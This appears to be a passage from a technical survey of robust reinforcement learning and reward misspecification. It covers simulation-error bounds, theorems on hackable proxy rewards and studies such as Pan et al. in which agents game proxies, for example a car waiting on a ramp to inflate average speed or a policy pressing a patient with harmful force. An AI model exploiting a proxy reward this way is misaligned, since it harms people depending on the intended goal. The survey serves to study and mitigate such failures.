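Rectangularity often lets the adversary choose environments that could not occur. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a single unknown number governs the transitions out of two states. The worst value for the agent is 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so no real environment can be worst in both. An agent that starts in either state with equal probability can guarantee an expected return of 0.25. If the designer makes the set rectangular by letting the number differ between the two states, the highest expected return the agent can guarantee falls to 0.

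The same thing happens to the delivery robot if its route crosses five corridors and the cleaners wax one of them each night. Suppose the robot has a 10 percent chance of falling in a waxed corridor. Its real risk is then 10 percent per trip, but a rectangular set allows all five corridors to be waxed at once, which raises the calculated risk to 41 percent.

A set can also be too large because the designer overestimated how much the environment could vary. Suppose the robot falls on the 20-step route with unknown probability $p$, and a fall ends the trip without a delivery. The expected return is then about $6.36-8.18p$, while the 60-step route reliably returns 0.94. If the set allows $p$ up to 0.1, the short route returns at least 5.54 in expectation, so the robust policy takes it. If the set allows $p$ up to 0.7, the short route's worst case falls to 0.63, so the robust policy takes the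 long route. If $p is actually 0.05, that choice lowers the expected return by about 5 points per trip. One alternative is to minimize worst-case regret, which gives less weight than worst-case return does to environments where every policy does badly.

Data can determine the size of the set of possible transition probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an earlier paper with the same title as Grand-Clément's notes, uses a confidence region that contains the true probabilities with a chosen probability, say 95 percent. With at least that probability, the robust policy's real return is no lower than its computed worst case. This guarantee covers only errors in estimating a fixed environment. If the cleaners change their brand of wax afterwards, the new dynamics may lie outside the region. Experiments are needed to check whether a set resembles the changes that actually occur.

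The worst case over fixed policies can also understate what an adaptive policy could achieve. Grand-Clément describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions without knowing which one always leads to a reward of 1 and which leads to nothing. The best policy without memory tosses a coin each time. With $\gamma=0.99$ it guarantees an expected return of 24.9, while a policy that remembers its first result guarantees 49.3. The advantage disappears if the set of possible environments also includes one in which both actions succeed half the time, because the agent has nothing to learn there.

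### How much a small modelling error can matter

The *simulation lemma* bounds the difference between a fixed policy's value in a single simulator and its value in the real environment. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $e$ be the largest *total variation* distance, over all states and actions, between the simulated and real distributions over next states. Total variation distance is the smallest amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

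Write $V$ for the policy's real value, $\hat V$ for its simulated value and $D$ for the largest difference between them in any state. With $P$ and $\hat P$ as the real and simulated transition probabilities under the policy, one step of the recursion gives

$$V-\hat V=\gamma\left[(P-\hat P)V+\hat P(V-\hat V)\right]$$

Since $V$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, moving a probability of $e$ changes its average by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. The second term in the brackets is an average of differences no larger than $D$. Therefore $D\le\gamma e/(1-\gamma)+\gamma D$, and rearranging gives

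$$D\le\frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible value is 100. An error of 0.001 gives a bound of 9.9, and an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 99, which is so close to the highest possible value that it rules out almost nothing.

Part of the problem is the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion charges for a fresh error at every step, and can end up displacing more than all of the probability. They instead track how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap. At least a fraction $1-e$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-e)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. With correct rewards, this leads to

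$$D\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

No better bound is possible under the same assumptions, because a two-state example reaches it exactly. In the real environment, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, it has a probability $e$ at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave.

A policy trained in the wrong model can fall short of the truly best policy by twice the largest error from evaluating a single policy in that model, because the model may undervalue the truly best policy and overvalue the one that training selects.

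| Transition error $e$ | Original bound | Tight bound | Most that training in the model can cost, by the tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |

So even the tight bound gives almost no assurance about a policy trained in a simulator with a 1 percent error. By contrast, an error of at most 0.01 in the reward at each step changes a policy's value by at most 1, because it doesn't change which states the policy visits. The derivation applies to any quantity between 0 and 1 that accumulates over time, so it also bounds the error in a simulated safety cost.

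Total variation is also a crude measure for physical systems. If the real and simulated motions are both deterministic and the simulator puts a wheel one millimetre from where it really ends up, the two distributions over next positions don't overlap and $e=1$. The lemma then doesn't rule out any error, although the policy may work well. The bound describes the worst case, and only experiments can show how close a real simulator comes to it.

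### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Reward errors can be much larger than 0.01 per step, since a proxy may leave out whole parts of what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a policy by the proxy could make it worse by the true reward. They call two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

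$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two functions. A single pair of policies that the two functions rank in opposite ways is enough.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is safe if the robot's only choice is which set of rooms to clean. It never reverses the owner's preference between two sets, though it sometimes gives equal scores to sets the owner ranks differently. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

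The first proxy is also hackable if policies can be random. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and does nothing else scores higher on the proxy than one that always cleans the kitchen (0.5 versus 0), but lower on the owner's reward (0.5 versus 1).

Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the return under one function and lower it under the other. Skalse and colleagues consider sets that contain an open subset, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. They prove that two reward functions are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof uses the fact that expected return is the sum of reward times occupancy over all state-action pairs, which makes it a linear function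 of the occupancy measure. Each return that varies over the set therefore has one direction in which it increases fastest. If the two returns have different directions, some small step between policies in the set raises one return and lowers the other.

Restricting attention to good policies doesn't avoid the result, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies whose proxy return is within any fixed distance of the best. It also applies to the set of all nearly deterministic policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition too restrictive and bases its own definition on correlation between the proxy and the true reward.

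On a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. Skalse and colleagues gradually rotate the true reward towards one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Just before the first reversal, the proxy ranks that pair as equal and has not yet reversed any other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this argument also requires that the policies' occupancy measures don't all lie on a single line. If they do, a linear function that is equal at two different points is constant along the line, so the proxy would rank every policy as equal.

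*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses an extreme restriction of this kind. It proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable on a set of just two policies, the optimal policy for the repaired proxy and a reference policy. This protects against ending up worse than the reference policy, but doesn't cover the intermediate policies during training.

Hackability also doesn't mean that hacking will occur. The definition covers policy changes that raise the true reward and lower the proxy, as well as the reverse, so a dishwashing robot's proxy counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. Training on the proxy is very unlikely to find that policy, and failing to find it wouldn't make the robot worse at washing dishes. The theorem doesn't show how much true reward could be lost.

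### The same result for a wrong simulator

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem from wrong rewards to wrong transition probabilities. It calls two transition models *exploitable* if some policy has a higher return than another under one model and a lower return under the other. The earlier proof fails here because return is not linear in the transition probabilities. But in a finite process, return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so it is smooth enough to compare gradients. Either the gradients of return under the two models point the same way everywhere, and the rankings agree, or some small change to a policy raises its return under one model and lowers it under the other.

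On any set of policies with an open subset, an imperfect simulator ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order unless it preserves the whole ranking or gives every policy the same return. On finite sets, the conditions that guarantee a useful unhackable proxy reward don't guarantee a useful unexploitable model.

The size of these reversals is more manageable. Suppose a designer only minds a reversal if both models see a difference of more than $\varepsilon$ between the two policies. Using Lobel and Parr's bound, the paper shows that no such reversal can occur if the *effective horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

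$$H=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/e}}{2}$$

For $\varepsilon=1$ and a transition error of 0.01, this gives a horizon of 11 steps. Reducing the simulator's error tenfold, to 0.001, only roughly triples the horizon to about 33 steps, still well short of the 100 that correspond to $\gamma=0.99$.

### Why more training on a proxy can start to hurt

Hackability only requires that there be two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why training on the proxy often improves the true reward at first and then lowers it. The possible occupancy measures form a convex shape with flat faces. Training moves roughly in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then moves along that face. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than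 90 degrees, the first stretch improves both, but moving along the face may lower the true reward.

In an invented two-dimensional version, let $y$ be the share of parcels that the robot delivers, between 0 and 1, and $x$ the amount of driving at top speed, between 0 and 2. The proxy is $2y+x$, because the designer likes speed, and the true reward is $2y-x$, because speeding frightens people. Training starts with both at zero and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, until it reaches $x=0.5$, $y=1$, where the proxy is 2.5 and the true reward is 1.5. The robot now delivers every parcel, so only more speed can raise the proxy, and training continues to $x=2$, where the proxy is 4 and the true reward is back at 0.

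Karwowski and colleagues looked for this rise and fall in small grid worlds, random processes and tree-shaped processes, using proxies that blended the true reward with a random one, and found it in 19.3 percent of experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often rewards written by people fail in this way.

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$, the rule stops training once it moves at more than $90-\theta$ degrees to the proxy's direction, because some possible true reward within that angle would then start to fall. Stopping there prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This loss occurs because the rule guards against a fall in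 any possible true reward, even though most would have kept rising. If the designer's $\theta$ is too small, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a stronger claim about very capable agents. It gives conditions under which an agent that perfectly optimizes a fixed proxy based only on outcomes tends to do worse than a safety threshold, unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still produces something of value. The argument applies where random behavior is fairly harmless and skilled pursuit of an arbitrary goal is disastrous. These conditions are more plausible for an agent with broad control over the world than for a robot that can only carry parcels.

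### What a fixed dataset leaves out

Offline learning adds a further source of error, because the learner can't check its estimates by acting. Theorists measure coverage with a *concentrability coefficient*:

$$C^{\pi}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here $d^{\pi}$ is the policy's occupancy measure, scaled to sum to 1, and $\mu$ is each state-action pair's share of the data. A coefficient of 1 means that the data match the policy's behavior. The coefficient is infinite if the policy ever reaches a state-action pair that is missing from the data.

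The coefficient limits how much an error can grow when the policy changes. Since $d^{\pi}\le C^{\pi}\mu$ for every pair, a prediction error that averages $\epsilon$ over the data averages at most $C^{\pi}\epsilon$ over the policy's visits. In the earlier example, the human operators took the ramp on 2 trips in 100, and the learned policy takes it on 80. Counting one choice of route per trip, the coefficient is about 40. If the learner's prediction is off by 0.5 on the ramp and perfect elsewhere, its average error is 0.01 on the logs and 0.4 on the learned policy's trips.

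Pessimism reduces how much coverage is necessary. Suppose the learner can compute a lower estimate $L(\pi)$ that never exceeds the real return $J(\pi)$, and picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $L$. For any other policy $\pi^*$,

$$J(\hat\pi)\ge L(\hat\pi)\ge L(\pi^*)=J(\pi^*)-\left[J(\pi^*)-L(\pi^*)\right]$$

The learned policy therefore falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most the gap in brackets, which is small if the logs cover $\pi^*$ well. The logs need to cover only one good policy, not every policy the learner might consider. In practice, the lower estimates hold only with high probability, so the guarantee does too.

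Every algorithm needs some coverage. Suppose two buildings differ only at a ramp that never appears in the logs. In the first, the ramp leads to a delivery in 20 steps, for a return of 6.36. In the second, the robot tips over on the ramp at step 20, for a return of −1.82. The known route returns 0.94 in both. The logs have the same distribution in both buildings, so any algorithm must take the ramp with the same probability $q$ in both. Its regret is $5.42(1-q)$ in the first building and $2.76q$ in the second. The larger of these is at least 1.83 for any $q$, and logging more trips along the known route doesn't lower that bound.

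A pessimistic learner sets $q=0$, which is safe in the second building but loses 5.42 in the first. It is again optimizing the max-min objective, and the uncertainty set is every building consistent with the logs. Where the logs contain no data, they don't restrict that set, so the policy is as cautious as the rest of the logs allow.

The coefficient is hard to use outside small problems. Computing it requires the new policy's occupancy measure, which depends on an environment the learner can't interact with. With camera images, almost no exact state occurs twice, so the coefficient can be infinite even when the logs contain thousands of nearly identical views. The theory for finite processes doesn't establish whether a neural network will generalize correctly from those views.

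## Experiments that change the reward

The theorems show that for almost any imperfect proxy, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. They do not show how often ordinary training makes such a change, or by how much it lowers the true reward. To find out, an experimenter keeps the environment fixed, trains a policy on each of several rewards, and evaluates all the policies on a true reward that the learning algorithm never receives. If the policies differ in true reward by more than the usual variation between training runs, the difference comes from the rewards used in training.

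The experimenter usually writes both the proxy and the true reward. Such an experiment can show that a plausible mistake does harm, and under what conditions, but not what share of the rewards used in practice would fail, because the experimenter chose which mistakes to test. These mistakes are systematic, unlike the random noise that some experimenters add to the reward of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

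### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the founding study of this kind, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, which used nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulators. In the traffic simulator, the policy controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, either where an on-ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In the epidemic simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the policy sees each day's test results and then tightens, relaxes or keeps the social-distancing rules. In the glucose simulator, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth simulator is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

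Pan and colleagues sorted the errors in proxy rewards into three kinds. A *misweighted* proxy includes the right terms but gives them the wrong relative weights. An *ontological* error substitutes one measure of a concept for another, such as average speed for commute time. A *scope* error applies a measure to too small an area, such as only the road near the on-ramp.

| Simulator | Error in the proxy | Kind | True reward as networks grew |
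|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the on-ramp | Scope | Sudden fall |
| Epidemic | Penalizes harm to health too little | Misweighting | No fall |
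| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid | Penalizes jerky movement too little | Misweighting | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | Ontological | No fall |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of treatment cost | Ontological | Fall without a sudden drop |

For each task, the largest network was between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest. Larger networks got less true reward on five of the nine proxies: one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones, and the only one with a scope error. Nine cases are too few to rank the kinds of error, but the difference is plausible because a misweighted proxy still penalizes every harm to some extent.

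Agents can still go wrong in a case listed in the table as "No fall". The Riverraid proxy that penalizes shooting also rewards the plane for staying alive. Larger networks flew better and scored more points in the game, which was the true reward. But some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, where it survives without firing.

Besides network size, Pan and colleagues varied three other aspects of an agent's capability, each in one simulator. On the misweighted Riverraid proxy, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, a pattern that Karwowski and colleagues later explained geometrically. The same proxy had done no harm when only network size varied, so varying one kind of capability can miss harm that varying another reveals. In the traffic simulator, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, and finer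 steps lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed roughly constant. In the epidemic simulator, more testing gave the policy a clearer view of infections, but the proxy reward was similar and the true reward slightly lower. These last two results are not reward hacking in the strict sense, because the proxy did not rise, but they show that a more capable agent can still earn less true reward.

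### Sudden drops in true reward

For four proxies, the true reward fell sharply once the network reached a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these drops *phase transitions*, and the policies' behavior usually changed at the same size. When the proxy was average speed, small networks merged the self-driving car onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it permanently on the ramp.

An invented example shows why this works. Nine cars drive along a 3-kilometre stretch at 30 metres per second if nobody merges, and at 25 if a tenth car joins them. With the merge, all ten cars average 25 metres per second and take 120 seconds. If the tenth car instead waits on the ramp until the simulation ends after 600 seconds, the average speed rises to 27 metres per second, but the average travel time also rises, to 150 seconds. A stopped car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, while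 each extra second of waiting adds to the average travel time.

A designer could not have predicted the transition from the smaller networks' scores, so extrapolating from small agents to large ones is unsafe. However, a sharp drop between two sizes could be the result of one unlucky training run. The traffic result is more convincing because the change in behavior explains the change in both scores.

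A bad proxy can still correlate strongly with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 episodes, for policies from the first 1 percent of training and for the policies with the highest proxy reward. It was positive for every proxy they tested except average speed at the on-ramp, and often strong, even where the true reward fell. Correlation was usually lower for the trained policies than for the early ones, so a designer who checks a proxy on a barely trained policy will tend to overrate it.

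Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without the true reward, by comparing each policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy in the same situations. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. One detector scored 89 percent on the lane bottleneck but 45 percent on the epidemic. Another scored 88 percent on the epidemic but 57 percent on the scope error. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, and the test left out policies that were hard to classify. The approach can also flag good policies, because a policy that improves on the trusted one acts differently too. Other researchers later used the same simulators to test remedies that change the training.

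Later evidence, including results from the random problems of Karwowski and colleagues, also suggests that some flawed proxies do harm and others don't. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports that hacking across 15 environments depended on how often the reward arrives and how well it matches the true objective. But experts labeled only 2,156 of the 15,247 episodes, and automatic detectors labeled the rest. Some of those detectors check for a mismatch between proxy and true reward, so part of the result follows from how hacking was defined.

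### How much depends on the learning algorithm

Pan and colleagues used one learning algorithm per simulator. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) shows that a reward can work well with one algorithm and badly with another. This matters because people often design rewards by trial and error. In a survey of 24 experts, 92 percent had designed their latest reward that way, and Booth and colleagues note that an audit of driving rewards found the same habit in every publication it covered.

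Their test environment, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The true reward is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A proxy reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues tried nine values for each number, removed the proxies that obviously favor endless drinking, and trained ten agents on each of the remaining 5,196 under several settings of one algorithm.

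They then ranked the proxies by true reward under each setting and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Changing the discount factor gave values between 0.04 and 0.12, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. For 107 proxies written by experts, comparisons between four algorithms gave values from −0.08 to 0.25, so how well a reward works with one algorithm barely predicts how well it works with another.

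Two features of the experiment exaggerate this effect. The score adds up true reward over the whole of training, so a proxy with the right goal scores badly if the agent learns from it slowly. Averages over ten agents are also noisy, which pushes rank correlations towards zero. Luck contributed to the most extreme result, in which one proxy scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. When Booth and colleagues ran this pair 30 more times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap shrank by almost half but remained large.

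They also watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning spend an hour choosing a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the task. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the true reward alone, yet 97 percent of participants added rewards for other things. For 53 percent, the best policy under the submitted reward failed at the task in at least one layout of food and water.

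The most common cause was scoring how good each situation is without considering how the scores add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the order of the scores seems sensible. If the food is nine steps from the water, an agent on a lucky trip earns 2.7 on the way to the food, about 10 while eating until thirst returns, and −9 on the way back. The total is about 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, compared with 0.3 per step for staying at the water.

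Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants, or 68 percent, had overfitted their reward to an algorithm. This figure is weaker evidence. They counted a participant as overfitting if any reward the participant had tried earlier beat the final choice by 20,000 points with at least one of three standard algorithms. Over 5,000 episodes, 20,000 points is only four extra steps without hunger per episode. The test also ignored the algorithm settings the participant had chosen. It shows that most participants discarded a reward that would have worked better with some other algorithm, but it doesn't show that they chose badly for their own.

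### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do the trial and error through *iterative reward design*, in which a model writes several rewards as computer code, the system trains a policy on each, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs many such methods under the same conditions. In one example, the model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot arm learning to press a button, and all eight passed the code checks. After a million steps of training on each, the best policy succeeded 89 percent of the time and the worst never succeeded. Each reward trained only one policy, so some of that range may be luck, but valid code that mentions the right objects clearly doesn't guarantee a usable reward.

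The designers of these methods also rely on intuition, and the benchmark tested 30 of their design choices on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by task success
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the language model's prompt

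Even if none of the 30 choices had any effect, about one would show a clear improvement by chance with 95 percent intervals, so the four that did are probably not all luck. Many of the rest might help on other tasks, since effects varied widely from task to task. Two methods that combined a few simple choices ranked above all six published methods in the comparison. During its search, one of the two used a vision-language model to judge images of the robot instead of using the benchmark's score.

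### Comparing two rewards without training a policy

Training a policy on every candidate reward takes a lot of computation, and the result doesn't distinguish a reward that misstates the goal from one the algorithm can't learn from. A policy can also behave well even when its reward is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that prefers A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, which is what the user wants. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

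They propose comparing the reward functions directly, with a measure called EPIC distance. It has to ignore differences that don't matter, such as multiplying every reward by 2 or adding *potential shaping*. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. For the delivery robot, $\Phi$ could be higher near the addressee's office, so that each step closer earns a small bonus and each step away brings a penalty of about the same size. Over a long run, these terms cancel except for the one that depends on the starting state, so shaping never changes which policy is best.

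EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form that is the same for all shaped versions:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')-m(s)+\gamma\,m(s')-\gamma\,\bar m$$

Here $m(x)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $x$ and landing in a random next state, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random states. Raising $\Phi(s)$ lowers both $R(s,a,s')$ and $m(s)$, and the changes cancel, as they do for $\Phi(s')$. EPIC then draws a sample of transitions, computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardized rewards, and converts it to a distance:

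$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues prove that optimizing one reward when the other is correct leads to a regret of at most $16K\lVert R\rVert_2 D/(1-\gamma)$, where $D$ is the distance between the rewards and $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the correct reward. $K$ measures how much more often the two optimal policies make some transition than it appears in the sample, so it plays the same role as the concentrability coefficient in offline learning. The bound is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the regret cannot exceed 200, while the bound is at best $1600D$. The bound is therefore informative only if $D$ is below 0.125, which requires a correlation above 0.97.

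A proxy can have a small EPIC distance from the true reward and still contain a rare but disastrous error. Suppose a robot makes a single choice among 1,000 actions, half worth 1 and half worth −1. The proxy is correct for 999 of them but assigns 2 to the scanner trick, whose true value is −1. The correlation is 0.996 and the EPIC distance is 0.047, yet a robot that maximizes the proxy picks the scanner trick and gets the lowest possible true reward. The theorem still holds because $K$ is 1,000, but a designer who looks only at the distance would approve the proxy.

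EPIC also deliberately ignores how the environment works, so that its results can apply to environments nobody has seen yet. The random states in the formula may therefore form transitions that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward gives inaccurate values for such transitions, because it never trained on anything like them. EPIC can also treat two rewards as different when they rank all policies identically. For example, if a door opens half the time, a reward of 1 for trying to open it has the same expected value as a reward of 2 given only when it opens.

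In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret, as they define it. They propose a family of distances that gives both bounds by building the environment's transition probabilities into the standard form. The result holds only for those transition probabilities, so a designer who expects the environment to change has to recompute the distance for each version.

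None of these distances measures how easy a reward is to learn from. Shaping can make learning much faster, and EPIC ignores shaping by design. This may explain why *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found almost no correlation, among rewards written by language models, between distance from the benchmark's own reward and the success of the resulting policies (−0.08 on one group of tasks and 0.08 on another). The written rewards were still much closer to the benchmark's reward than random rewards were, at about 0.2 to 0.45 compared with 0.65 to 0.74. Gleave and colleagues, by contrast, found that distance predicted training success in their experiments. EPIC seems useful for rejecting a reward unrelated to the task, but it's a poor guide for choosing among reasonable rewards to train on.

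### Comparing a reward with a person's preferences

EPIC needs a correct reward to compare with, and outside benchmarks nobody has one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare the reward with a person's preferences instead. Someone who knows the task ranks a set of trajectories, which are recordings of behavior from start to finish. The reward ranks the same trajectories by their returns. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* is the version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

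$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

In the paper's example, a driving reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above a parked car under this reward. A person would probably prefer the parked car. The reward's ranking and the person's agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

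The coefficient can miss flaws in a reward. In the same example, if the person ranks only the three individual outcomes, the reward orders every pair as the person does and scores a perfect 1. A robot maximizing that reward would still accept any crash risk below one in six. Rankings of single recordings don't show how the reward trades a small chance of disaster against a likely gain, so the set has to include gambles. The coefficient also can't detect disagreement about behavior outside the set, such as a scanner trick that no robot has discovered yet. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend varied trajectories, which they collected from partly trained agents with different rewards.

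In the study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better policies 65 percent of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93 percent of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The conditions were favorable because the "expert" ranking came from the task's true reward and so contained no mistakes.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task with real human judgments. The participants adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained on the final rewards from the six people who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the five who didn't see it. The standard errors were 18 and 20 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The coefficient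 also didn't save much work, since participants made 44 adjustments on average with it and 50 without.

### Whether the true reward is a fair judge

In most of these experiments, a single formula determines whether a policy did well. At least two of the five failures that Pan and colleagues found depend on a formula that people could reasonably dispute. In the glucose simulator, the proxy is the patient's health risk and the "true" reward is money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. That is a failure for a patient who struggles to pay, but a patient with good insurance might call it an improvement. In the epidemic simulator, the larger network kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it lost true reward because it imposed rules before the public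 could see a reason for them. Both results show that pursuing one goal can damage another, but whether the policy failed depends on whose goals count. The car stuck on the ramp is a clearer failure, because its passengers never arrive.

A true reward can also be too generous. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated human-shaped robot, has reference rewards for walking and crawling. The BIRD experimenters trained 67 policies on rewards written by language models, and nine of them earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward. Only two human raters watched the videos, and they judged all nine policies unnatural. Both were BIRD authors who knew the purpose of the study, though not which method had produced each clip. Unnatural movement is also not necessarily wrong, since an owner who only wants the robot to cross a room may not care how it moves.

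But the experimenters also ran a check that doesn't depend on subjective judgment. They wrote policies by hand that hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned about as much reference reward as the trained ones, even though a robot rocking in place is neither walking nor crawling by any standard. If an experiment like Pan's used such a reward as the true reward, a policy that learned to rock in place would count as a success.

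Human raters make different mistakes. On Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks, raters gave an average completion score of 0.45, while the benchmark's measure averaged 0.24. They often couldn't tell from the video whether the tool was touching its target. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. A separate reward for the patient's preferences revealed this. A vision-language model was no more accurate than the human raters, and its scores differed most from the benchmark's on the most successful policies.

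An experiment is therefore more convincing when the experimenter scores policies on two independently designed measures, as Assistax allows, and tries to cheat the true reward by hand. Scoring a few deliberately bad policies requires no training, and if any of them gets a high score, the experimenter needs a better true reward before drawing conclusions about the proxies.

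## Experiments on training with a reward known to be imperfect

A designer who suspects that a proxy reward is flawed but can't write a better one can still change how the policy trains on it. The methods in this section keep the proxy but limit how far the policy relies on it. They differ mainly in how they decide where the proxy stops being trustworthy. The experiments test whether a policy trained this way earns more true reward than one trained only to maximize the proxy.

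### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer gives each terrain a weight but never thinks of lava, because the training map has none. In the test map, 5 percent of the cells are lava.

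Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of terrain features with unknown weights $w$. Let $\pi_{\tilde w}$ be the policy that the written weights $\tilde w$ produce on the training map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behavior on that map:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto\exp\left(\beta\,J_w(\pi_{\tilde w})\right)$$

$J_w$ is the return under the true weights, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $w$, given the reward the designer wrote. A penalty for lava has no effect on a map without lava, so the written reward provides no information about the penalty, and a large one remains as probable as it was before.

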